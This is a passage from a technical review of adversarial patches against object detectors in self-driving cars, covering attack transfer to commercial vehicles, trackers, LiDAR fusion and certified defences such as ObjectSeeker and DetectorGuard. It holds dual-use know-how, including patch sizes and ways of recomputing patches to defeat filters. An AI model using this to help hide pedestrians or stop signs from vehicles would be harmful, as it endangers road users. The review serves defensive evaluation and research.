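Liu and colleagues report the best transfer results. One of their patches transferred from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, and another, computed on Faster R-CNN, lowered YOLO's mAP from 65.7% to 0.02%. But the invalid pixel values make this weak evidence about printed signs, and Schack and colleagues call their own printed patches non-transferable.

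Poor transfer is also a problem for patches on the object. Xue (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attributes it to the usual practice of computing a patch on a single model, and proposes computing one patch on several detectors together. An attacker could do the same for a remote patch, but the patch would then have to affect distant boxes in all of those detectors, and in some of them distant pixels may have little effect on a box.

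The largest test on real cars used patches on traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands and drove them past signs on the roof of a car park. They reproduced three published attacks, each computed on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, and applied them to stop signs and speed-limit signs. Counting only the signs each car can read, there were 30 combinations, and they tested each one three times.

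The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successes were against stop signs on the same car. One of them used an attack with a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%, so success on research models was a poor predictor of success on this car.

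*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported deceiving one commercial system. Together, these results show that an attacker without access to the model can sometimes succeed, at least with a patch on the sign. Lack of access would also hinder an attacker using a remote patch, which would have a weaker influence on the detection.

### From a missed detection to a missed stop

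A driving system uses a tracker to link detections from successive frames. The tracker keeps an object in memory for some time after the detector loses it, so a patch that hides a pedestrian in half of the frames may have no effect on how the car drives.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether patches on stop signs would make a simulated car run them. They filmed printed signs at distances from 45 to 4 metres and recorded how often four detectors found them. They fed these detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a route planner and brakes. In ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles per hour, none of the five existing attacks they tested made the car run a stop sign. The highest success rate for an attack against the detector alone was 71.2%.

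The detector (YOLOv2) missed the sign 66% of the time even without a patch, so most of that 71.2% was not due to the attack. Both figures are averages over nine distance bands and include misses at distances where the detector could not find an unaltered sign.

The attacks failed mainly because they were weak at distances where the car still had room to stop. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had the sign in memory before the car had to brake.

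Wang and colleagues then recomputed the attacks for the range between the stopping distance and the farthest point at which the detector finds the sign. They also included small signs more often in the computation, because an approaching car records more frames of a sign from far away. The share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose by about 70 percentage points on average. When pedestrians wore patterned T-shirts, the original attack led to simulated collisions in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned one in about 82%. A tracker therefore does not guarantee safety, although an attacker has to take it into account.

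This is harder with a sign on the pavement, because a remote patch is weakest when it looks small. Under the same assumptions as before, a sign beside the pedestrian must be 4.2 metres wide to span 100 pixels at 15 metres. The attacker could place it nearer to the approaching car, but it would then leave the camera's view sooner.

Tracking increases the distance at which the sign has to work. In one setting that Wang and colleagues tried, the tracker drops an object after the detector misses it in 40 consecutive frames. At 20 frames per second that takes two seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 27 metres. To remove a pedestrian whom the system is already tracking, the sign would have to hide her in every frame from 42 metres down to 15. At 42 metres, the sign would have to be almost 12 metres wide.

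Huang and colleagues' printed patch would not have achieved this. It left about 52% of the stop signs undetected, so if each frame were an independent trial, the chance of 40 misses in a row would be practically zero. Another setting deletes the track after five misses. Under the same assumption, the chance of missing any given five frames in a row is about 4%, so the tracker would sometimes lose the sign and pick it up again a few frames later. Real misses tend to cluster, which improves the attacker's chances, but a patch that works in half of the frames is still far from hiding a sign during a whole approach.

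Some commercial cars keep a detected sign in memory for much longer than a tracker does. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack that works with a probability of 90% at each of 20 such moments, independently, succeeds overall only 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that success rates of 50% to 90% by the usual measures could fall to 6.6% or less when they took this memory into account.

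A simulated car without such a memory is easier to fool. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a car in the driving simulator CARLA braked as soon as it detected a stop sign with enough confidence. It stopped for the normal sign but drove past an altered one. The alteration was again on the sign itself.

*DeepBillboard* (2018) describes patterned roadside billboards that mislead a steering network, and tests them on recorded drives, not on an actual autonomous vehicle. A steering network outputs one angle for the whole image, so a billboard does not have to suppress a separate box for each pedestrian. For detectors, *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) uses simulated streets with adversarial patches on the billboards. Researchers could add a tracker and brakes to such scenes to test the sidewalk claim directly.

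### Cars with laser scanners

Many self-driving systems combine cameras with LiDAR, which uses laser pulses to measure the distance to surrounding surfaces. A flat printed sign does not remove a pedestrian from the laser measurements, so engineers often see the combination as protection against attacks on the camera.

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, tested this with patches on the road surface. Their targets were six detectors that combine both sensors and one, BEVFormer, that uses only cameras. They first computed which parts of the image an attacker could exploit:

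$$x' = x\odot(1-M) + p\odot M, \qquad \min_{p,\,M}\; L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{mask}}$$

The pattern p can change any pixel of the image x, and the mask M sets the strength of the change at each place, from 0 to 1. The first loss falls as the detector's scores fall, the second falls as the mask gets closer to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. The mask therefore stays high only where changing the image helps to hide objects. Cheng and colleagues call a detector object-sensitive if the mask is on average more than three times as strong on objects as on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise.

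Two of the seven detectors were globally sensitive. For each detector, one patch was then computed for the road and another to attach to a chosen object. The table gives mAP for the road patch and the chosen object's detection score for the attached patch.

| Detector | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on the road | Score of target, no patch | Score of target, patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
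| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The patch on the object worked against every detector. The road patch worked only against the two versions of BEVFusion, whose AP for pedestrians fell from about 0.99 to 0.24 and 0.34. If the road patches had simply covered objects, the other five detectors would probably have lost accuracy too. Laser data cannot fully explain why those five resisted the road patch, because BEVFormer resisted it without using laser data.

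The attack suits a stationary car. Cheng and colleagues computed each road patch for a particular scene, such as a junction where the car has stopped while other vehicles and pedestrians come and go. The patch affected people and vehicles that were not there when it was computed, which is one of the advantages described in the sidewalk claim. But they describe the affected objects as being near the patch, so these results are not evidence that it can affect distant objects.

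They also tested a printed patch on a closed road, with a camera on a tripod. They arranged three pedestrians in the same positions as in an existing recording, then replaced the recording's front-camera images with their own photographs in 30 frames and kept its laser data. The pedestrians' average detection score was 0.672 without the patch and 0.217 with it. One printed patch can thus weaken several detections at once even when the laser data is undisturbed, although the test did not include a moving car or a tracker.

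### Compared with a patch on the object

A patch on the object can be much smaller than a remote one. Cao and colleagues printed theirs on a sheet of A4 paper, attached it to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from a car as it approached. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but did not find the person at all when it carried the pattern. A sheet of A4 is 21 centimetres wide, less than a tenth of the width calculated for a remote patch at 10 metres.

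Schack and colleagues tested patches on the objects and a patch away from them in the same indoor scene. Seven-centimetre patches on the objects reduced the detector's confidence in the cup from 0.78 to zero, in the bottle from 0.67 to zero, and in the pictured person from 0.70 to 0.19. The tennis racket needed an 11-centimetre patch. The results are only loosely comparable because the patches on the objects attacked YOLOv5, while the remote patch attacked YOLOv3.

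| | Patch away from the object | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A place in the camera's view | The object itself, or a person willing to wear the patch |
| Objects hidden | Possibly several with one patch | Usually the one that carries the patch |
| Size | About 2.8 m wide at 10 m for YOLOv3; possibly under 1 m for some attention-based detectors | An A4 sheet on a pedestrian; 7 to 11 cm on household objects |
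| Reliability when printed | Weaker with distance and in bright light; about half of the stop signs still detected in the best outdoor test | Complete loss of a pedestrian in one filmed approach; 2 successes in 30 combinations on commercial cars |
| As the camera moves | The patch changes position relative to the object and can leave the picture first | The patch stays with the object |
| Conspicuousness | Large, but can resemble an advertisement | Small, but visible on the target |

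People would notice a colourful square almost 3 metres wide, but they might not recognise it as an attack, since streets are full of posters and billboards. A sticker on a stop sign is smaller but more obviously out of place, while a pattern on a T-shirt attracts little attention. Cheng and colleagues suggest using existing camouflage methods to disguise a road patch as dirt or rust. Restricting the pattern this way would probably weaken it.

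A fixed camera removes several of the difficulties. With a 60-degree view, a patch 1 metre from the lens has to be only 28 centimetres wide to fill 100 of 416 pixels, and one at 3 metres has to be 83 centimetres wide. The patch also keeps the same size and position in every frame. Lee and Kolter's printed patch hid moving objects under this condition, and their webcam demonstration is closer to this situation than to a car approaching a crossing. The attacker still has to know the detector and get close to the camera, where he could also cover the lens. But a covered lens is easy to notice, while an operator who relies on automatic alerts may assume the corridor is empty when the detector reports no people.

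## Defences when the patch may be anywhere

A remote patch can make a detector miss a stop sign that looks normal, and the patch may be on a wall at the other side of the picture. Inspecting the sign won't reveal the patch, and software can't single out the sign for inspection because the detector has reported no box for it. A defence against remote patches therefore has to deal with the whole image.

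Remote placement also gives the defender an advantage. A remote patch leaves all of a pedestrian's pixels intact, so the detector still has a complete picture of her if the defender can remove the patch or block its influence. Removing a patch from her chest would leave a hole in that picture. The defender can also remove more of the image than the patch covers, since blacking out a third of the image leaves her fully visible if she is in the other two thirds.

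### Spotting or blurring the patch

Adversarial patches look noisy, which suggests that a second network could learn to spot them. Saha and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect whether an image contained a patch, and it recognised 98.27% of the images with their universal corner patches. They then recomputed the patches to also make this classifier output "no patch", and its accuracy on the attacked images fell to 5.54%.

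The extra goal weakened the patches only slightly, raising YOLOv2's mean AP from 56.24% with the old patches to 57.66% with the new ones. The new patches were clearly weaker for a few categories, such as buses, whose AP rose from 65.21% to 77.57%, close to the 80.61% on clean images. For aeroplanes, AP rose only from 29.66% to 33.17%. Saha and colleagues note that a defender could retrain the classifier on the new patches and the attacker could respond again, but they did not explore this further.

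Blurring the image had a similar outcome. A light blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its 7-by-7 neighbourhood, raised mean AP under attack from 56.24% to 71.53%. When Saha and colleagues computed the patch with the blur included, mean AP fell to 53.25%. A weighted average is differentiable, so the attacker can use the gradient through the blur to find a coarser pattern that survives it.

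Both defences looked strong against patches made for an undefended detector but failed against patches made with the defence in mind. A high score against the first kind of patch shows only that the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it. For a convincing test, testers must recompute the patch against the complete system, including any filter or alarm, and allow enough time for the computation to succeed.

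### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data so that the detector learns to withstand them. Saha and colleagues tried it with patches updated 30 times each, and again with patches updated 2,000 times. The table gives mean AP.

| Training | Clean images | With universal patch |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.85 | 56.24 |
| On patches with 30 updates | 70.47 | 50.47 |
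| On patches with 2,000 updates | 64.01 | 41.55 |

Both retrained detectors did worse than the original, with or without a patch. The longer training run took almost six days and still produced a poor detector. Saha and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for patches because each training example takes so long to compute.

Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, fine-tuned a YOLOv3 detector on COCO photographs, each with an 80-by-80-pixel patch at a random position. The patches could overlap objects. Fine-tuning raised the detector's mAP under attack from 26.1 to 41.9 and lowered its mAP on clean images by less than a point.

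The strength of the attack may explain much of the disagreement. Chiang and colleagues tested with patches that had received at most 30 updates, whereas Saha and colleagues' universal patches had received tens of thousands. In a second experiment, with patches on people, Chiang and colleagues retrained the detector on patches with 30 updates. Its mAP was then 90.1 against patches with 10 updates but only 48.6 against patches with 100. The detector had learned to resist patches about as strong as those in its training, and an attacker can make stronger ones by running more updates.

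### Learning to mask the patch

Chiang and colleagues' own defence leaves the detector unchanged and puts a second network, MaskNet, in front of it. MaskNet gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies the image by these values before detection, so a value of 0 turns a pixel black. During training, the attack computes each patch against both networks together. Training then adjusts MaskNet's weights to reduce the detector's loss, so MaskNet learns to black out patches and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

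The table compares this with other defences on COCO. The "noise" column gives mAP when the patch has a random pattern instead of the computed one, which shows how much mAP falls because the patch covers objects or looks strange.

| Defence | Clean | Noise | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 48.1 | 26.1 |
| Penalty on influence from outside the box | 34.9 | 31.2 | 15.7 |
| Filter for rough areas | 48.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
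| Adversarial training | 51.6 | 49.4 | 41.9 |
| MaskNet | 52.0 | 48.5 | 46.8 |

The computed pattern lowered the undefended detector's mAP by 22 points more than noise did. With MaskNet, the difference was only 1.7 points. The attack still lowered mAP by 5.2 points, but noise produced about two thirds of that loss. Chiang and colleagues also measured how far the attack moved the detector's features from their clean values. The average distance was 1.381 without the mask and 0.286 with it. This reduction is relevant to remote patches because they can affect a distant object only by changing features that all the boxes share.

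The filter in the third row detects areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Its score of 44.0 overstates its robustness, because the attack did not account for the filter. When Chiang and colleagues made the patches smoother, mAP with the filter fell to 39.5, even though smooth patches did less harm to the undefended detector.

The second row shows the penalty that Saha and colleagues designed against corner patches. It did badly here partly because these patches could cover objects, and a detector that relies only on what is inside the bounding box has no protection against a patch placed there. But most of the low score comes from the drop in performance on clean images, which was 17 points in this version and less than one in the original. The comparison may therefore reflect a poor reproduction of the method as much as a weakness in it.

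These results are promising for remote patches, but Chiang and colleagues average over all positions, so the results do not measure performance on remote patches alone. MaskNet's performance can also depend on where patches appeared in its training images. In the experiment with people, moving the patch from the middle of the person to the bottom of the box lowered mAP from 88.6 to 81.7. MaskNet sometimes left part of a patch visible, or blacked out so much that the detector missed people at the edge of the picture. It has no guarantee of robustness, so a stronger attack might still defeat it.

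### A guarantee from small receptive fields

Some defences come with a proof that no patch of a given size, however the attacker computes it, can hide a particular object. Researchers call such an object certified. The usual score is certified recall, the share of real objects in a test set that are certified.

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, presented the first defence of this kind against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network in which each output depends on only 33 by 33 pixels. If a patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels wide and neighbouring outputs s pixels apart, the number of affected outputs along each side is at most

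$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

Xiang and Mittal used a 32-pixel patch in an image of 416 by 416 pixels, where the outputs are 8 pixels apart. The patch can affect at most 8 by 8 outputs, or 64 out of 2,304.

The system uses these outputs as follows:

1. It sets all negative scores to zero, so that no output can count as evidence against an object.
2. It adds up the scores in overlapping windows of 8 by 8 outputs and marks the places where the total is high enough to suggest an object of any kind.
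3. It erases the marks that lie inside a box from the ordinary detector, because that box accounts for them.
4. If a large cluster of marks remains, the ordinary detector has probably missed something, and the system raises an alarm.

To certify an object, the evaluator takes a clean image and chooses a patch position. At worst, an attacker can reduce the scores of the affected outputs to zero, so the evaluator sets them all to zero and repeats the second step. If a large enough cluster still marks the object, no patch in that position can hide it without causing an alarm. The object is certified if this holds for every position considered.

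An over-patch lies on the object, a close-patch lies fewer than 8 outputs (about 64 pixels) away, and a far-patch lies beyond that. With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, certified recall on Pascal VOC was 24.6% for far-patches, 18.6% for close-patches and 7.5% for over-patches.

The far-patch figure is low mainly because the second network processes only 33 pixels at a time and so is poor at recognising objects, even in a clean image. A far-patch cannot change the marks on the object, because a window that includes part of the object extends at most seven outputs beyond it. Xiang and Mittal likewise blame the weakness of such classifiers and expect better ones to raise the figures.

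The defence slightly reduced accuracy on clean images, with AP falling from 92.9% to 92.4%. Running both networks on one graphics processor took about 103 milliseconds per image, compared with 54 for the detector alone, and a second processor removed nearly all the added delay. False alarms are a more serious problem. They occurred in 4.0% of clean images on Pascal VOC and 1.7% on KITTI's road scenes. At 20 frames per second, 1.7% is roughly one false alarm every three seconds. An alarm also doesn't show where the hidden object is, so a car would have to brake or hand control to the driver.

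### A guarantee from masking half the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) obtains a stronger guarantee with a simpler idea. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal evenly spaced lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same with the other side. This gives 120 masked images in addition to the original.

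Suppose a patch is on the left of the picture and a pedestrian is on the right. If a vertical line passes between them, blacking out everything to its left removes the whole patch. The masked image is then identical to the one the system would have produced without an attack, so the detector's output on it is identical too. If the detector finds the pedestrian in that masked image without an attack, it will also find her with any patch in the same place. The defender does not need to know where the patch is, because the system tries all the lines.

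The remaining difficulty is that the detector may find the same pedestrian in dozens of masked images, and the system has to remove the duplicates without letting the attacker exploit the removal. It drops a box from a masked image if a box from the original image covers more than 60% of it. The attacker controls the original image, so he could try to create a false box there that causes the system to drop the good one. But a false box that covers 60% of the good box must usually cover part of the pedestrian too. If g is her true box, m the box from the masked image and b any box that causes its removal, then

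$$\frac{|g\cap b|}{|g|} > \frac{0.6\,|m| - |m\setminus g|}{|g|}$$

The bars denote area, and m∖g is the part of m outside her true box. For example, suppose the true box has an area of 100 and the masked box m has an area of 60, 10 of it outside the true box. The right-hand side is then (36 − 10)/100, so b covers more than 26% of the pedestrian. Whichever box survives, the output includes a correctly labelled box that overlaps her. The system then merges similar remaining boxes, which can only enlarge them.

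The certificate in the main tests requires only some overlap, so a box around one foot would count, as would a box labelled "person" that filled the whole image. Xiang and colleagues also tested a stricter version for far-patches, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5. With the detector YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of the objects in Pascal VOC, compared with 58.9% under the looser rule.

The table gives certified recall under the looser rule for a square patch that covers 1% of the image. "Swin" is a two-stage detector based on the Swin Transformer.

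| Detector | Photographs | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR | Pascal VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| YOLOR | COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin | Pascal VOC | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| Swin | COCO | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

Xiang and colleagues reran DetectorGuard with YOLOR under the same conditions and obtained 32.7%, 25.1% and 12.0% on Pascal VOC. Their own method's figures rose to 61.9%, 49.8% and 21.5% when they no longer required it to certify labels, which DetectorGuard does not do.

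### Why distance helps the defender

In these tests, a far-patch is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's height or width. The lines are only about 3% apart, so several fall in the gap. Therefore, for every far-patch, at least one masked image shows the whole object and none of the patch. With an over-patch, any line that removes the patch also removes part of the object, and the attacker can choose the most damaging position.

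Still, the method certified only 58.9% of objects against far-patches, although Xiang and colleagues had set YOLOR to find 80% of them in clean images. One likely cause is that the system ignores boxes with confidence below 0.8 in masked images. The black area hides no part of the missing objects in the relevant images, but it may also lower the detector's confidence by removing the scene around them or by looking unnatural. In addition, an object is certified only if it passes with the patch in every far position.

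Patch size strongly affects the attack but has little effect on this guarantee. When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall for far-patches and close-patches barely changed, because masking half of the image can cover a large patch as easily as a small one. That range includes the 5.8% patch that Saha and colleagues used to hide objects from YOLOv2.

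A far-patch can be less than one object height from the object, in which case it is not a remote patch. Ten percent of a 416-pixel image is 42 pixels, which is more than the height of a distant pedestrian but a small fraction of the height of a train. The over-patch group includes patches that lie inside the object's box without touching the object, such as one on the tarmac between an aircraft's wing and tail.

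These defences are weak against patches that surround an object. No straight line separates a car from a patterned mat beneath it, so any mask that removes the whole mat also removes the car. Three strips around a car cause the same problem. The far-patch and close-patch results therefore do not apply to these attacks, even though the pattern covers none of the car.

The basic method also fails against several separate patches, such as two signs on opposite sides of a crossing. Xiang and colleagues tried combining masks in pairs to defend against two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image. On 200 photographs, 51.7% of objects passed the check when the patches were far from the object, and 5.1% passed when the patches overlapped it. These figures are estimates rather than guarantees, because they checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of patch positions.

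### What the guarantee costs and leaves open

ObjectSeeker lowered AP on clean images by about one point, from 94.3% to 92.9% for YOLOR on Pascal VOC. Its main drawback is speed, because the detector has to run 121 times per image. Using eight graphics processors made it 6.6 times faster, and with further optimisations Xiang and colleagues reached 40 milliseconds per image, or 25 frames per second. DetectorGuard certified more objects than ObjectSeeker when computing power limited the detector to fewer than about 20 runs per image.

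Xiang and colleagues also suggest applying the masks to only some of the frames in a video. This would suit a car with a tracker. If the tracker drops an object only after two seconds without a detection, a masked check every second could keep it tracking a pedestrian, provided that the method can protect that pedestrian.

Certification requires the true boxes and a clean image, so it can measure performance on a test set, but a car on the road cannot use it to check whether a particular person is certified. An uncertified object may still be hard to hide. The proof covers every position and any pixel values, including patterns that no printer could reproduce, so a real attacker has a harder task than the attacker assumed in the proof.

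ObjectSeeker needs only the boxes that a detector outputs, so it could work with newer detectors without changes to their design. These include attention-based detectors, which are vulnerable to small corner patches because attention directly connects distant parts of the image. Once a mask has blacked out the patch, the patch can no longer affect detection through that connection. The share of certified objects would depend on how well such a detector works when large areas of the image are black, which would have to be measured.

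### Using context to reveal an attack

*Connecting the Dots* uses the context around an object to detect attacks on Faster R-CNN. For example, if a stop sign disappears from the detector's output, the crossing and the painted stop line are still there. A separate network links all the regions the detector proposes to one another and to the scene as a whole. For each region, it records a context profile, made up of the region's features and how information from the other regions changes them.

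The defence also trains one autoencoder for each category and one for background. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, but it does this well only for inputs like its training data. If an attack makes the detector label a stop sign "background", the background autoencoder receives a profile that does not resemble background. It therefore reconstructs the profile poorly, and the large error reveals the attack.

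The paper measures performance by the probability that an attacked region has a larger error than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For attacks that hide objects, this probability was between 0.968 and 0.984 on Pascal VOC and COCO. An earlier method that ignores context scored between 0.620 and 0.687.

Context accounts for less of this success than the comparison suggests. Using only the features of each region, without its links to other regions, the same defence scored between 0.954 and 0.976. Adding the links raised the score by at most 0.014. The links helped more against attacks that change an object's label, raising the score for digital attacks on Pascal VOC from 0.866 to 0.938. But a region's features already contain some information from its surroundings, so removing the links does not remove all context.

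False alarms are again a concern. In a test on 1,000 altered stop signs that the detector had misclassified, the defence caught 54% and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean regions. With 300 regions per image, that rate would produce a false alarm in roughly every third or fourth image.

All these attacks changed the object itself, so the results may not carry over to remote patches. The check assumes that the rest of the scene gives reliable evidence about the altered region, but a remote patch can disturb the features of many regions at once, including those used as evidence. If it also stops the detector from proposing a region around the pedestrian, there is no profile to check. The attacks also targeted only Faster R-CNN and did not try to deceive the autoencoders. The patch classifier of Saha and colleagues had likewise scored well until an attack took it into account.

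### Limiting strong features

If remote patches work by producing abnormally strong features, limiting the strength of features would address the cause. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, this method restored much of an image classifier's accuracy, even when the patches were recomputed to defeat it. It is therefore one of the few defences without a proof of robustness that have remained effective against an attacker who knew about them, but a classifier is easier to defend than a detector.

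In a convolutional detector, a limit on feature magnitude would have to apply in the early layers, at the patch's own position, because the disturbance may have shrunk to a normal magnitude by the time it reaches a distant pedestrian. Even with an early limit, a larger patch could make up for weaker features by affecting more positions.

The method may suit attention layers better. The match between a query and a key cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so limiting the lengths also limits how much attention one token can attract. In the earlier example of a 625-token image, holding the patch token's score to 2 instead of 8 would cut its share of the weight from 83% to about 1.2%. A strict limit would also prevent the detector from concentrating on useful tokens, and only an experiment could show how much that would reduce accuracy.
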